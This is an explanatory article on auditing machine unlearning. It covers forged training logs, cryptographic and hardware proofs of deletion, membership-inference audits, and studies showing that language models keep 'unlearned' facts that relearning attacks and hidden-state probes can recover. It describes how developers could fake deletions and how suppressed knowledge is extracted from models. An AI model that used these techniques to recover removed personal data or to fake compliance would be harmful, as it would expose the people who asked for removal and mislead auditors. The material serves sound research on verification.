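A stricter verifier can catch an edited log. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured how much ordinary rounding changes the results of a training step. Existing forgeries, including the look-alike swaps of Zhang and colleagues, often left errors several orders of magnitude larger. A verifier with the original hardware and software might even demand an exact match. But neither check would catch a developer that retrained with look-alikes, because the steps in its log are genuine.

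Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculated how many possible records could serve as forgeries. In the one-weight example, a substitute works perfectly if $(x - y)\,x = 2$, or equivalently

$$y = x - \frac{2}{x}$$

Infinitely many records satisfy this, including $x = 4$, $y = 3.5$. But on a graph they form a curve with no area, so a randomly drawn point has zero chance of landing exactly on it.

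Approximate forgeries take up some space, but not much. Consider the same kind of model with $d$ input numbers per record, where $d$ is at least 2. Take all records whose inputs lie within a distance $R$ of zero and whose $y$ is between $-R$ and $R$. The share of them whose gradient is within $\varepsilon$ of the target is at most

$$\frac{d}{d-1} \cdot \frac{\varepsilon}{R^2}$$

With two inputs, $R = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the share is 0.02%. For small enough $\varepsilon$, it shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon^d$, so forgeries become extremely rare when records have many inputs. Dixit and colleagues prove related limits for simple neural networks and, under further assumptions, for more general models. They argue that forged records would therefore look unusual and that auditors could detect them with statistical tests.

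Suitable substitutes are rare, so a forger is unlikely to guess one, but Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that a forger can find one by solving the equation. The substitute must still be something that could be real data. In an image, for example, every pixel must have a value between 0 and 255. Suliman and colleagues suspect that finding an exact forgery within such limits may be computationally infeasible even for simple models.

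Copies are a bigger problem for the argument from rarity. If a second newspaper printed the report of the woman's arrest word for word, substituting one copy for the other would give the same gradient and look ordinary. Thudi and colleagues ask whether someone who has built a castle from borrowed Lego blocks, and must return one, may leave the castle alone because another friend has lent an identical block. An honestly retrained model could also learn about the arrest from the second copy. The developer cheats only if it uses that copy more often than random sampling would, to make up for the one it deleted.

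### Proving the computation with cryptography

Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, take up the suggestion to audit the procedure. Their system, which they presented at the SaTML conference in 2025, makes the developer produce the evidence. In *Doe v. InformData*, by contrast, the judge expected it from the person whose record was gone. The system works in four steps:

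1. The developer commits to its data and model by publishing hashes of them. California's deletion platform uses the same kind of code to disguise phone numbers. The hashes do not reveal the data, but the developer cannot swap in different data later without changing them.
2. It publishes a proof of training. This is a cryptographic proof that the agreed training program, run on the committed data, produces the committed model. Anyone can check it without seeing the data or the weights.
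3. When someone asks for a deletion, the developer updates the model and moves the record's hash from the list of training data to a list of deleted data. A proof of unlearning shows that it ran the agreed unlearning program and that no record is on both lists.
4. The person who asked receives a short proof that their record is on the deleted list, and therefore not in the training data.

Each later update needs its own proof that no deleted record has come back and that the list of deleted records has not lost any entries. The developer has to keep this list for the same reason California's data brokers do.

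The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. The software has to turn the whole training run into a huge set of small equations, and the proof shows that the developer knows numbers that solve all of them. A simple linear model trained on 100 records of ten numbers each required about eight million equations. The proof of training took four and a half minutes to produce. Proving that ten records had been removed by retraining took another five minutes, and checking that proof took nearly two.

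The largest model Eisenhofer and colleagues tested was a neural network with roughly 50 weights and one hidden layer of four neurons. Its proof of training needed 42 million equations and took 24 minutes, although an ordinary laptop could train such a network in under a second.

Unlearning methods that needed less computation also needed less for their proofs. One method subtracts the updates that the developer saved when it first trained on the record, and its proof took less than half as long as the proof for retraining. But subtraction leaves the record's effect on later updates in place, so a valid proof would show only that the developer did the subtraction correctly.

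Even a proof of full retraining may not reveal a dishonest choice of minibatches. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *zkUnlearner* that a developer can select minibatches that imitate the deleted data and then honestly prove every calculation. They propose having a publicly checkable random process select the minibatches instead. That process could still pick a near-copy of the deleted record, so their system also flags remaining records that have almost the same effect as the deleted one. Someone still has to decide whether a flagged record is a disguised copy or another person's legitimate data.

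### Larger models and trusted hardware

By late 2026, researchers were working on proofs for models far larger than a four-neuron network. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates the computing resources needed for proofs for language models with between 125 million and 13 billion weights. Each estimate is the sum of separate measurements of individual operations, made on artificial data with the dimensions of real models. The estimates cover one passage of 512 tokens (words or parts of words). A training run on a trillion tokens would contain almost two billion such passages.

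*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a way to combine the proofs of individual training steps into one certificate for the whole run. It presents fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, as the natural place to start. The developer can leave the large model fixed and train only a small added part, so there is much less to prove. Such a proof could show that the woman's arrest report was absent from the fine-tuning data, but not whether the original model had trained on it.

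The same overview describes a proof that a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor. This proof takes less computation, and the amount does not grow with the length of the training run. But a score does not show which data the model was trained on, so this kind of proof cannot establish that data was deleted.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes another design, ZkAudit, which separates the proof of training from later audits. The developer first commits to its dataset and weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can then request further computations, with proofs that the results are correct. For example, an auditor could check whether a particular sentence appears in the dataset without receiving the dataset.

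Trusted hardware avoids most of this mathematics. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that even the computer's operator should not be able to read or alter. The processor signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program running inside. If that program trains a model and signs a hash of the data it used, an outsider can check the signature instead of repeating the training. The outsider must still trust the chip's manufacturer and assume nobody has found a way around the protection.

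*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) notes that the most widely available trusted hardware is in ordinary processors, where training a large model is often impractical. It proposes doing the heavy calculations on graphics chips (GPUs) and having the trusted processor repeat a random sample of them. The system is meant to prove that training protected people's privacy, but a developer could also use it to prove deletions.

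Random checks are better at catching widespread cheating than cheating over a single record. Suppose the trusted processor repeats 1% of all steps. If the developer cheats in 1,000 steps, the processor will almost certainly catch at least one. If the deleted report affected only one step, the chance of catching the developer is 1%.

Newer GPUs have their own trusted environments. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reported that these did not yet work across several GPUs, while the largest training runs use hundreds or thousands. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) had described a system that also encrypts the connections between GPUs. This removes one obstacle, but a large training run would need the same protection across a whole cluster of machines.

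### Models and data outside the proof

A proof of unlearning covers only the data and model the developer committed to, so the developer could keep using the old model on another machine. Eisenhofer and colleagues leave this problem out of their system. A separate kind of proof can show that a particular answer came from a committed model. That would protect users who demand a proof with every answer, but it would not reveal whether the developer also uses the old model privately.

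The developer could also keep a copy of the deleted data and train a second model on it without publishing any commitment. The proof for the committed model would still be valid. A cryptographic proof about one dataset cannot rule out another copy, because copying a file leaves no trace in the original.

Deleted data can also return to the committed model. Eisenhofer and colleagues attach an identifier to every record, so a developer could create a fake user and add the same text again under a new identifier. A public log of all additions might reveal the repeated text, but an honest user might also have submitted it. A proof that one exact version of the newspaper report is gone also doesn't rule out a lightly edited version, because any edit changes the hash.

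The system also assumes that people gave the developer their own data and can identify it later. The woman in the example never gave the developer anything, and she may not know whether it used the report, or which version.

Finally, the developer has to prepare for the proof in advance. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) observe in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* that these proofs depend on compatible training methods, retained records or special infrastructure, which ordinary AI services often lack. A developer that trained a model without them would have to reproduce the entire training run before it could prove anything about a deletion. Even then, inspectors would have to check the developer's computers for other copies, and like the auditors of California's data brokers, they could search only the systems they knew about.

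## Audits that can expose the data they check

A developer that kept no training log and prepared no cryptographic proof can still let an auditor test the finished model. The auditor tries to tell from the model's responses whether it still reflects the removed data. This usually means using that data as input, so to test whether a model still reflects the woman's arrest, somebody has to keep a copy of the report about it.

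### Comparing the loss on one item

Membership inference usually starts from the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. If the text has $n$ words and the model gives the word at position $t$ a probability $p_t$ after reading the words before it, the loss is

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p_t$$

A loss of 2.0 corresponds to giving the correct word a probability of about 14%, and a loss of 3.0 to about 5%.

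Suppose an auditor trains some models with the newspaper report and some without it. The models that saw the report have an average loss of 2.0 on it, and the others average 3.0. Within each group the losses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. The developer's model has a loss of 2.2. To see which group it fits better, the auditor divides the height of one curve at 2.2 by the height of the other:

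$$\exp\!\left(\frac{(2.2-3.0)^2-(2.2-2.0)^2}{2\times 0.5^2}\right)=e^{1.2}\approx 3.3$$

A loss of 2.2 is therefore about 3.3 times as likely from a model that trained on the report as from one that did not, which is some evidence against the developer but far from proof.

An auditor of unlearning should ideally build the first group from models that trained on the report and then unlearned it. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, prove that unlearned items occupy different positions in a model's internal representations than items the model never saw. A test that treats the two as alike overstates how well unlearning worked, so an item can pass even though the model has not forgotten it.

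An audit can also wrongly suggest that a model has kept information it never had. In a soft token attack, the auditor adjusts the numbers fed into a language model until the model produces a chosen text. Chen, Szyller and colleagues (2025) showed in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* that this can draw out text the model was never trained on.

### Why auditors plant test items

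The test is much weaker for a single item in a large language model. One report among billions of pages may barely change the loss, and a second newspaper's version of the story can lower it just as much. If the average losses with and without the report were 2.9 and 3.0 instead of 2.0 and 3.0, even a loss of exactly 2.9 would be only 1.02 times as likely from a model trained on the report as from one that wasn't. In practice, the auditor wouldn't know these averages, because training even one large model for comparison costs too much.

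In a student project at Stanford, Megan Mou found that loss-based tests barely beat random guessing at identifying the items a language model had unlearned. A different test, which used the model's weights, identified up to 99% of them. An auditor who can inspect the weights may therefore be able to work out what a developer removed, even without being given the forget set.

Canaries make the statistics easier. A canary is a test item that an auditor plants in the training data, such as an invented news report about an invented person. The auditor writes many canaries and randomly chooses which to include, so the ones left out show what loss to expect from a model that wasn't trained on them. If 400 independent canaries have an average loss of 2.9, multiplying the factor of 1.02 for each canary makes the result about 3,000 times as likely from a model that trained on them as from one that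 didn't. The test puts nobody's privacy at risk because the people in the reports don't exist.

But canaries only test how well a procedure removes canaries. They don't show whether the developer also ran the procedure on the woman's report, and a developer who recognizes the canaries could remove them more carefully than other data. They also have to be in the data before training starts.

Auditors can also check their own tests by leaving some data undeleted on purpose. *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability* (2026) does this with a system that finds photographs of the same person. Out of 676 people whose removal had been requested, the researchers secretly kept 14. A standard membership inference attack scored 0.531, where 0.5 is guessing, and an average over all 676 people also missed the violation. Ranking the people individually put 13 of the 14 among the 14 most suspicious. An audit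 that reports only an average could easily miss one person whose data a developer kept.

### Two audits of unlearning methods

Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, use the canary idea to test claims about $\varepsilon$, the limit on how far unlearned models may differ from retrained ones. In each run they pick a random half of the candidate items, train a model on them and the retained data, and then unlearn them. The other half never enters the training data. The auditor sees the unlearned model and guesses which candidates were in the training data. If the unlearning worked, about half of the guesses should be right.

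Better guesses imply a larger $\varepsilon$. In the simplest case, the auditor has to tell an unlearned model from a retrained one, and the two are equally likely beforehand. If $\delta$ is zero, the auditor's chance of being right is at most

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

An auditor who is right 95% of the time has odds of 19 to 1, so $\varepsilon$ must be at least $\ln 19$, or about 2.9. Guessing thousands of items correctly in one run can prove a much larger lower bound, because luck is much less likely to explain that many correct guesses.

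The table lists these lower bounds for three common methods that had no valid guarantee. Higher numbers mean worse unlearning. The photographs come from CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, and the text is lines spoken by Shakespeare's characters.

| Method | Photographs | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|
| Training further on the retained data only | 81.5 | 16.06 |
| Gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set | 79.5 | 0.17 |
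| Hessian-based update, which estimates how the weights would have settled without the forget set | 142.5 | 4.18 |

The Hessian-based method did worst on the photographs even though it has a mathematical proof. The proof assumes a convex loss, one shaped like a bowl, which neural networks don't have. The figure of 142.5 is for a forget set of more than 2,000 images, so it does not measure how exposed any single image was.

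The audit returned very low bounds for two methods whose proofs do apply to neural networks. Although a high bound can disprove a claim of unlearning, a low bound cannot confirm it. For one of the methods, Sarmasarkar and colleagues raised the guaranteed $\varepsilon$ as high as 100,000, which is practically no guarantee, and the audit still returned a bound of about zero. Either the method forgets far better than its proof guarantees, or the audit isn't sensitive enough to detect what the method fails to forget.

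The audit also requires the auditor to choose the data for dozens of training runs. That is practical for a small image classifier, but for a large language model only the developer could do it. Even then, the audit would test the unlearning procedure, not whether the developer had carried out a particular request.

*Auditing Machine Unlearning* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an audit meant to avoid these drawbacks. It is based on "proof of ignorance", the idea that a model should be able to demonstrate that it does not know something. The audit needs no retrained model for comparison and no changes to the original training. In tests on ten unlearning methods and six datasets, retraining and fine-tuning methods passed. Methods that work by making the model worse at its task failed and also damaged the model. Hessian-based methods failed too, even those with a formal certificate.

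The two audits' results match for Hessian-based methods but seem to conflict for fine-tuning, which did badly in the first and passed the second. The methods may have differed in their details. Sarmasarkar and colleagues also used many reruns to search for any statistical trace across thousands of items, and a less computationally intensive audit could miss faint traces. A developer that fine-tunes its model could then choose the audit it expects to pass.

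### What an auditor learns about everyone else

*Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost* (Tang, Joshi and Kundu, 2026) considers a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other. The developer may do only part of the unlearning. The auditor follows the rules but is curious about the other people in the training data. Both know the forget set, so the privacy at stake is that of people whose data the developer kept and who never asked for an audit.

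The auditor sends inputs to the model and sees the probabilities it returns, with some random noise. These probabilities shift slightly if the developer skipped part of the unlearning, and also if a particular person's record is among the retained data. When that record resembles the forget set, the same inputs reveal both shifts, so an auditor who can detect one can often detect the other.

Let $\alpha$ be the chance that the audit passes a developer who cheated, and $\alpha'$ the chance that it fails an honest one. Let $\beta$ be the auditor's advantage in guessing whether a certain record is in the retained data, so that the guess is right with probability $(1+\beta)/2$. Leaving out error terms that shrink as the training set grows, Tang and colleagues prove that

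$$\beta \ge \min(\kappa, 1)\,(1-\alpha-\alpha')$$

$\kappa$ (kappa) is larger when the record affects the model in much the same way as the forget set does, and when the developer's cheating is subtler. For one record in their experiments, $\kappa$ was 2.96 when the developer had done 90% of the unlearning. By their formula, it would be about 0.3 if the developer had done none.

If both error rates are 5%, an audit that can catch a developer who did nothing also lets the auditor guess correctly about that record at least 63% of the time. If the audit can catch a developer who did 90% of the work, that figure rises to 95%. To catch smaller violations, the auditor needs more detailed information about the model, which also reveals more about the people whose data is in it.

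The proof covers only convex models, such as logistic regression, and a standard one-step unlearning method. It also assumes that the auditor chooses inputs without knowing the record in question. Tang and colleagues checked the result on artificial data with four categories, then ran similar audits on neural networks trained on shopping records and small photographs, but did not test language models. As the auditor sent more inputs, the audit made fewer mistakes and revealed more about who was in the retained data. Ten random inputs were enough to expose a developer who had done only a tenth of the unlearning.

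Most people would lose little privacy, because most retained records had almost nothing in common with the forget set and so had a $\kappa$ close to zero. A few had much higher values, and the leak was greater when the forget set was small or came from a single category. If the developer removes only the woman's arrest report, the people most exposed are probably those in similar reports.

Anyone else who can send the same inputs and see the same probabilities could make the same guesses. The audit therefore adds the most risk when the auditor gets better access than ordinary users, such as access to exact probabilities that a chatbot doesn't display.

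The obvious remedies don't remove the conflict. If the developer adds noise to the probabilities, the auditor can compensate by sending more inputs. The developer could forbid inputs that reveal something about retained records, but it would have to identify those records. Training with differential privacy limits what the auditor can learn about people and about whether the developer cheated. With a cryptographic proof, the auditor doesn't have to query the model, but Tang and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer can get around such schemes too. They recommend combining several of these protections and say that nobody yet knows how to build an audit that is both private and hard to cheat.

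### Widening a gap and hiding it

Removing information can expose the people who asked for its removal. If a chatbot used to answer questions about someone and now refuses, the refusal suggests that the person had something removed. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* reports that unlearned texts remained detectable with very high confidence, and that unlearning could even reveal more about those texts.

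Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, tried to give the developer evidence of removal without revealing to outsiders what was removed. They judged eleven unlearning methods by four criteria: how much the model forgets, how much it retains, whether an outsider can tell what was unlearned, and whether the developer can show that the model unlearned the requested data. They tested Llama models of three sizes on two main benchmarks, one with questions about invented authors and one with news and books.

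None of the eleven methods met all four criteria. DPO failed only because outsiders could tell what the model had unlearned, since it teaches the model to give easily spotted answers such as "I don't know". Three others failed only because they damaged what the model was supposed to retain.

The developer's evidence is the gap between the log probabilities that the original and unlearned models assign to an answer. For each word, the developer subtracts the unlearned model's log probability from the original model's, then averages the differences over the answer. If the original model assigns the word "shoplifting" a probability of 50% and the unlearned model assigns it 1%, the gap for that word is $\ln 50$, or about 3.9. For retained data, the gap should be close to zero.

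Three of the methods often left too small a gap to separate the forget set from the retained data. GapWiden fixes this by training the unlearned model further, penalizing gaps below 6 on the forget set and nonzero gaps on the retained data. A gap of 6 means the original model gives each word about 400 times the probability that the unlearned model does. Widening the gap makes the evidence clear, but it also makes the unlearned data easier for outsiders to spot.

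GapVeil therefore does not give the public access to the unlearned model. When a user asks a question, the original model drafts an answer and the developer's software measures the gap for that draft. If the gap is small, the user gets the draft. Otherwise, the software discards the draft, bans the words that carried its content and has the original model try again, up to three times. If every draft has a large gap, the user gets the one with the smallest.

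With the largest model and the largest forget set of invented authors, the average score for retained knowledge rose from 0.631 to 0.955, and the score for the developer's evidence rose from 0.944 to 0.997. On the news benchmark, the retained-knowledge score fell from 0.569 to 0.380. The forget set contained half of that benchmark's data and shared so many names and phrases with the other half that the software also rejected legitimate answers.

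The average score for hiding the removal reached 0.993, but this overstates the protection. Under this score, an attack that does worse than guessing counts as harmless, although an attacker could reverse the guesses. Tiwary and colleagues also measured the attacker's advantage in either direction, from 0 for guessing to 0.5 for perfect detection. That advantage ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 before GapVeil and from 0.11 to 0.15 afterwards. The worst methods improved a great deal, but the attacker kept some advantage against every method.

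### A mark on the data

The gap shows that the developer changed a second model's behaviour on the requested data. The original model still writes the answers, and the gap doesn't show that anyone removed the data from it. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a method that changes only how a model selects its words masks the information, and that anyone with full access can restore it. GapVeil is therefore closest to blocking an output, one of the four things a developer may mean by removal.

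Even for the unlearned model, a wide gap is doubtful evidence, because GapWiden trains the model on the same score that the developer later presents as proof. A model retrained without the arrest report would probably assign its wording a somewhat lower probability, but nothing in that retraining would make every word 400 times less likely. The developer has in effect marked the report as something to avoid, which the model can do only by recognizing it. Tiwary and colleagues acknowledge that someone with access to the weights could in theory use the gap to extract the data that people asked to delete, and they warn against using the method on models whose weights are public.

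The developer also computes the score, using two models that nobody outside the company can see. An outsider has to trust the company's account of what it did, as with the forged training logs that Thudi and colleagues described.

The replacement answers can also cause harm. In one example, the original model correctly answered that an invented geologist taught at the University of Karachi. With GapVeil, it answered that she was "not tied to any educational institution". If the model did this with a real person's arrest, it might replace an accurate report of a dropped charge with a false story.

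### Who could hold the forget set

Unlike the companies that receive Pennsylvania's deletion list, an auditor of an AI model would often be seeing the information for the first time. Hashing the forget set, as California does with its deletion lists, wouldn't keep the information from the auditor, who has to run the actual text through the model to measure the model's loss on it. A collection of everything people have asked a model to forget would be more revealing than either state's list.

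The woman could keep her own text and run the test herself. She would learn nothing new about herself, and no one else would need a copy. But she would have only one item, the test is weakest on a single item, and few chatbots show the probabilities she would need.

A regulator could pool thousands of requests to strengthen the statistics, and could punish a developer that failed. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models this as a contest in which the developer weighs the cost of unlearning against the chance of being caught by an audit and the resulting penalty. If cheating saves a developer 1 million dollars and the audit catches one cheat in five, the penalty has to exceed 5 million to make cheating unprofitable on average. A weak test thus requires a severe penalty, which an honest developer would also face if the audit wrongly failed it. The regulator would also hold a file that many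 people would want to steal or subpoena.

*TrustErase* (2026) assigns verification to a separate authority, which trains the original model, holds the secrets needed to check it and, when users ask, tests the companies that serve it. Few AI companies would let an outsider train their models. A more modest version would use an independent auditor, legally bound to secrecy, who receives the forget set for one audit, works on the developer's premises and deletes the set afterwards. The regulator would get the result and could order the developer to repeat the removal.

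This seems the best available option, because the person who sees the sensitive text has no use for it and the regulator doesn't need to store it. But the duty of secrecy would have to cover the model's responses as well as the forget set, since Tang and colleagues' result concerns people who are not in the forget set. Somebody would also have to check that the auditor had deleted its copy.

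## Language models that still hold what they were made to forget

An auditor who sees only a model's answers cannot tell whether the developer erased a fact or trained the model not to reveal it. To find out, researchers have examined models' internal calculations or trained the models a little more to see whether the fact comes back. Most of this work concerns approximate unlearning.

### Three ways to change the model

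The most direct method, gradient ascent, runs training backwards to raise the loss on the forget set $F$:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \eta \, \nabla \ell(\theta_{\text{old}}; F)$$

Each step makes the model less likely to produce the text it is meant to forget. But the loss has no upper limit, so the method can keep changing the weights until the model produces nonsense. Developers therefore usually combine it with ordinary training on the retain set, a combination called gradient difference.

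Negative preference optimization (NPO) slows itself down instead. It multiplies each gradient ascent step by

$$w = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

where $r$ is the text's current probability divided by its original probability and $\beta$ is a setting. At the start $r$ is 1, so $w$ is 1 too. With $\beta = 1$, once the text is 100 times less likely than it was, $w$ falls to about 0.02 and the model hardly changes any more. Even so, Tiwary and colleagues found that NPO damaged what the model was supposed to retain.

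A developer can also train the model to give a new answer to the old question, such as "I don't know" or a wrong date. This changes the response but may not change whatever the model used to produce the right answer.

Other methods disrupt the model's internal representations. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and after each layer every word has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that the next layer works from. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains the model to move the hidden states for the forget set towards a randomly chosen list of numbers. It also penalizes changes to the hidden states for other text. When a question is about the forgotten topic, the later layers therefore receive something close to noise.

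### How a fact can survive without reaching the output

A small example shows how a model can stop giving an answer without losing it. Suppose one number $r$ in the last hidden state is 1 if the World Health Organization (WHO) began in 1948, and −1 if it began in 1949. The model gives each year a score, $s_{1948} = r$ and $s_{1949} = -r$, and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(1948) = \frac{e^{s_{1948}}}{e^{s_{1948}} + e^{s_{1949}}}$$

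Since the right answer is 1948, $r$ is 1 and the model gives that year a probability of 88%. Suppose unlearning changes the last step so that both scores equal $r$. The probability falls to 50%, and someone testing the output would conclude the model was guessing. But $r$ is still 1, and changing a single weight back would restore the answer.

In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this. Under their assumptions, a model's output can reveal nothing about a fact while its hidden states contain as much information about it as before. Experiments are needed to find out whether real unlearning methods produce this result.

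### Retraining on some facts to recover others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, set a strict standard for removal. After a model is made to forget the year the WHO was founded, its weights should look the same as if the WHO had been founded in 1949 and the model had learned and unlearned that date, apart from chance differences between training runs. No method could then recover the year from the weights.

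For one test, the researchers collected major events of the twentieth century and their years. They wanted facts that reveal as little as possible about each other. For example, knowing when the WHO began does not help anyone work out the year of the first moon landing. They divided the facts into five groups of 157 and made a version of Llama 3 with eight billion weights unlearn all five. Then they retrained it on four groups and tested it on the fifth. The unlearning used plain sentences and the retraining used multiple-choice questions, so the test did not depend on one way of wording a fact.

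The retraining did not include the answers for the fifth group. If the model now gets them right, those answers must have stayed in its weights, and the unlearning only made them harder to retrieve. Retraining on the other facts seems to undo a general tendency to suppress this kind of answer.

Deeb and Roger measured the result with a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

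The researchers tried to remove the dates and two other sets of facts that the model had learned in its original training, using gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. The recovery rate was at least 88% whenever unlearning left the model's other knowledge mostly intact. On the dates, the model could still recover much of its accuracy even when RMU was strong enough to ruin its other knowledge.

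The 88% figure includes lucky guesses, because a model that knows nothing still gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. If the original model scored 68%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean the unlearned model scored about 60%. If we subtract the 25 points that guessing provides from both scores, the unlearned model would have recovered about four-fifths of the original's knowledge.

Deeb and Roger also checked that retraining does not just teach the model to guess better. They invented people with random birth years and took a model that had never seen them. After they retrained it on some of these people, its best score on the others was 31.2%, not far above chance.

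The invented birthdays gave a different result when Deeb and Roger first taught them to the model by fine-tuning and then made it unlearn them. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the rates for gradient difference and wrong answers were below 35%. A model may store facts from a short round of fine-tuning more superficially than facts from its original training, which would make them easier to remove. Deeb and Roger tried only one set of fine-tuned facts, but their result suggests that the many tests that use invented people may make a method look better than it would on a real newspaper report from the original training data.

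This kind of retraining can prove that information remained, but information it fails to recover may still be there. A method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that uncovering some would not uncover the rest. Deeb and Roger tried to build a hard case by training a model to hide certain birthdays while still giving others. The model's accuracy on the hidden birthdays was 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%.

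The test also needs hundreds of unrelated facts that the developer removed in the same way. Like a test with canaries, it can show how well an unlearning method works, but not whether a developer removed a model's knowledge of one woman's arrest.

### How the newest methods hold up

Most unlearning methods still fail when someone retrains the model. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes earlier work in which fine-tuning on a handful of unrelated examples restored most of the knowledge that a method called RMU had suppressed. That work concluded that unlearning, like training models to refuse harmful requests, mainly obscures knowledge.

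In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated Deeb and Roger's test on the same kind of historical dates and got much better results by combining newer techniques. The original model, Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights, scored 68.4%.

| Method | Score after unlearning | Score after retraining on other dates |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 46.1% | 64.0% |
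| NPO | 27.9% | 63.4% |
| RMU | 33.0% | 64.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.0% | 51.5% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 32.7% | 39.4% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 30.9% |

MLP Breaking trains parts of the model to produce outputs unrelated to their old ones. The two additions, CIR and MCU, control which aspects of the hidden states the unlearning changes.

Hidden states vary mostly along a few main directions, which reflect things that many texts share, such as topic and grammar. Xiao and colleagues found that ordinary unlearning mainly changes these directions. Retraining on any similar text then changes them back, because similar text uses them too. From a simplified model of training, they derive the share of a change that retraining reverses:

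$$\text{share recovered} \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma^2 T}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the hidden states along a direction, $T$ is the number of retraining steps and $c$ is a constant. If retraining reversed 90% of the change along a main direction, it would reverse only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

MCU therefore excludes the main directions when it calculates what to change, so that the unlearning acts on details particular to each text. To test this explanation, Xiao and colleagues excluded the same number of randomly chosen directions instead. On questions about computer security and biology, this gave essentially no more protection than CIR.

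The best combination ended at 30.9%, compared with about 25% for guessing, and the model's score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 65.1% to 63.8%. This is a large improvement on the methods Deeb and Roger tested. It still does not prove erasure, because Xiao and colleagues concentrated on retraining and did not test whether carefully worded prompts could bring the facts back. They also used models with eight or nine billion weights, which are small by current standards.

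Another technique for making unlearning more durable, sharpness-aware minimization, has worked less well. According to the survey, small changes to a model's weights can reverse unlearning done with NPO, and the technique is meant to prevent this. But in Xiao and colleagues' test on dates, adding it to NPO lowered the score after retraining only from 63.4% to 62.9%.

Other researchers retrain the model on the forget set itself. *BLADE* (2026) reports that this weakened the unlearning achieved by both its new method and a recent rival. Such a result is harder to interpret because the retraining supplies the facts being tested, so even a model that had never seen them would learn some. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) therefore includes a model retrained from scratch for comparison. Models that had unlearned through gradient ascent, NPO or "I don't know" answers rapidly regained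 the lost knowledge. The paper's new method resisted relearning better, but not as well as the model retrained from scratch.

### Reading the hidden states

Researchers can also look for the information without retraining the model. They train a probe, a small program that predicts the forgotten answer from the model's hidden states. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained one probe per layer on 80% of the forget set and tested each on the rest.

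One question was when, according to Elton John, the television presenter Paul O'Grady had hosted a stag party for him and David Furnish. The correct answer was 2005. After unlearning with NPO, the model answered 2004, but a probe on one of its last layers produced 2005. Across three sets of test questions, probes generally recovered more than the models' answers revealed.

RMU had passed an earlier test of this kind, in which simple probes only chose among a few options. Reisizadeh and colleagues used probes that could write free text and found much more. A probe that finds nothing may therefore be too weak.

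The paper's own method, PARS, trains the model against such probes so that less of the forgotten knowledge can be recovered from its hidden states. On news articles, it left a knowledge score of 40.1, compared with 63.7 for the original model. Retraining on a small part of the forgotten news raised the score to 45.3, while a model treated with NPO reached 50.1, so PARS did modestly better. The comparison lacks a model retrained without the articles, so it is unclear how much of the 40.1 comes from hidden memory and how much the model could have scored without ever seeing them.

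In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, published in January, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) tried to measure how much unlearning removes from a model. They compared the hidden states of the original model, $B$, with those of the unlearned model, $U$, by measuring how much each reveals about $Y$, which records whether a given text belongs to the forget set. The results are in bits, and one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

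"Unlearned knowledge" is the information about $Y$ that only the original model's hidden states contain. "Residual knowledge" is the information that both models' hidden states contain, so it survived the unlearning. Together they make up everything the original hidden states reveal about $Y$:

$$I(Y;B) = \text{unlearned} + \text{residual}$$

Goel and colleagues estimate these amounts by training a simple probe on each model and requiring the two probes to agree. They tested five unlearning methods on versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen that had seven to nine billion weights and had learned facts about invented authors. They also calculated forget quality, a standard measure of how closely an unlearned model's behaviour matches that of a model trained only on the retained data. These are the results for Llama. SimNPO is a simpler version of NPO.

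| Method | Forget quality | Unlearned knowledge (bits) | Residual knowledge (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Retraining from scratch | 1.00 | – | 0.002 |

SimNPO had the best forget quality of the five methods but left about 70 times as much residual knowledge as retraining. If half the texts come from the forget set, a probe that errs equally often in both directions would be right about 86% of the time with 0.41 bits of residual knowledge, 72% with 0.14 bits, and 53% with 0.002 bits.

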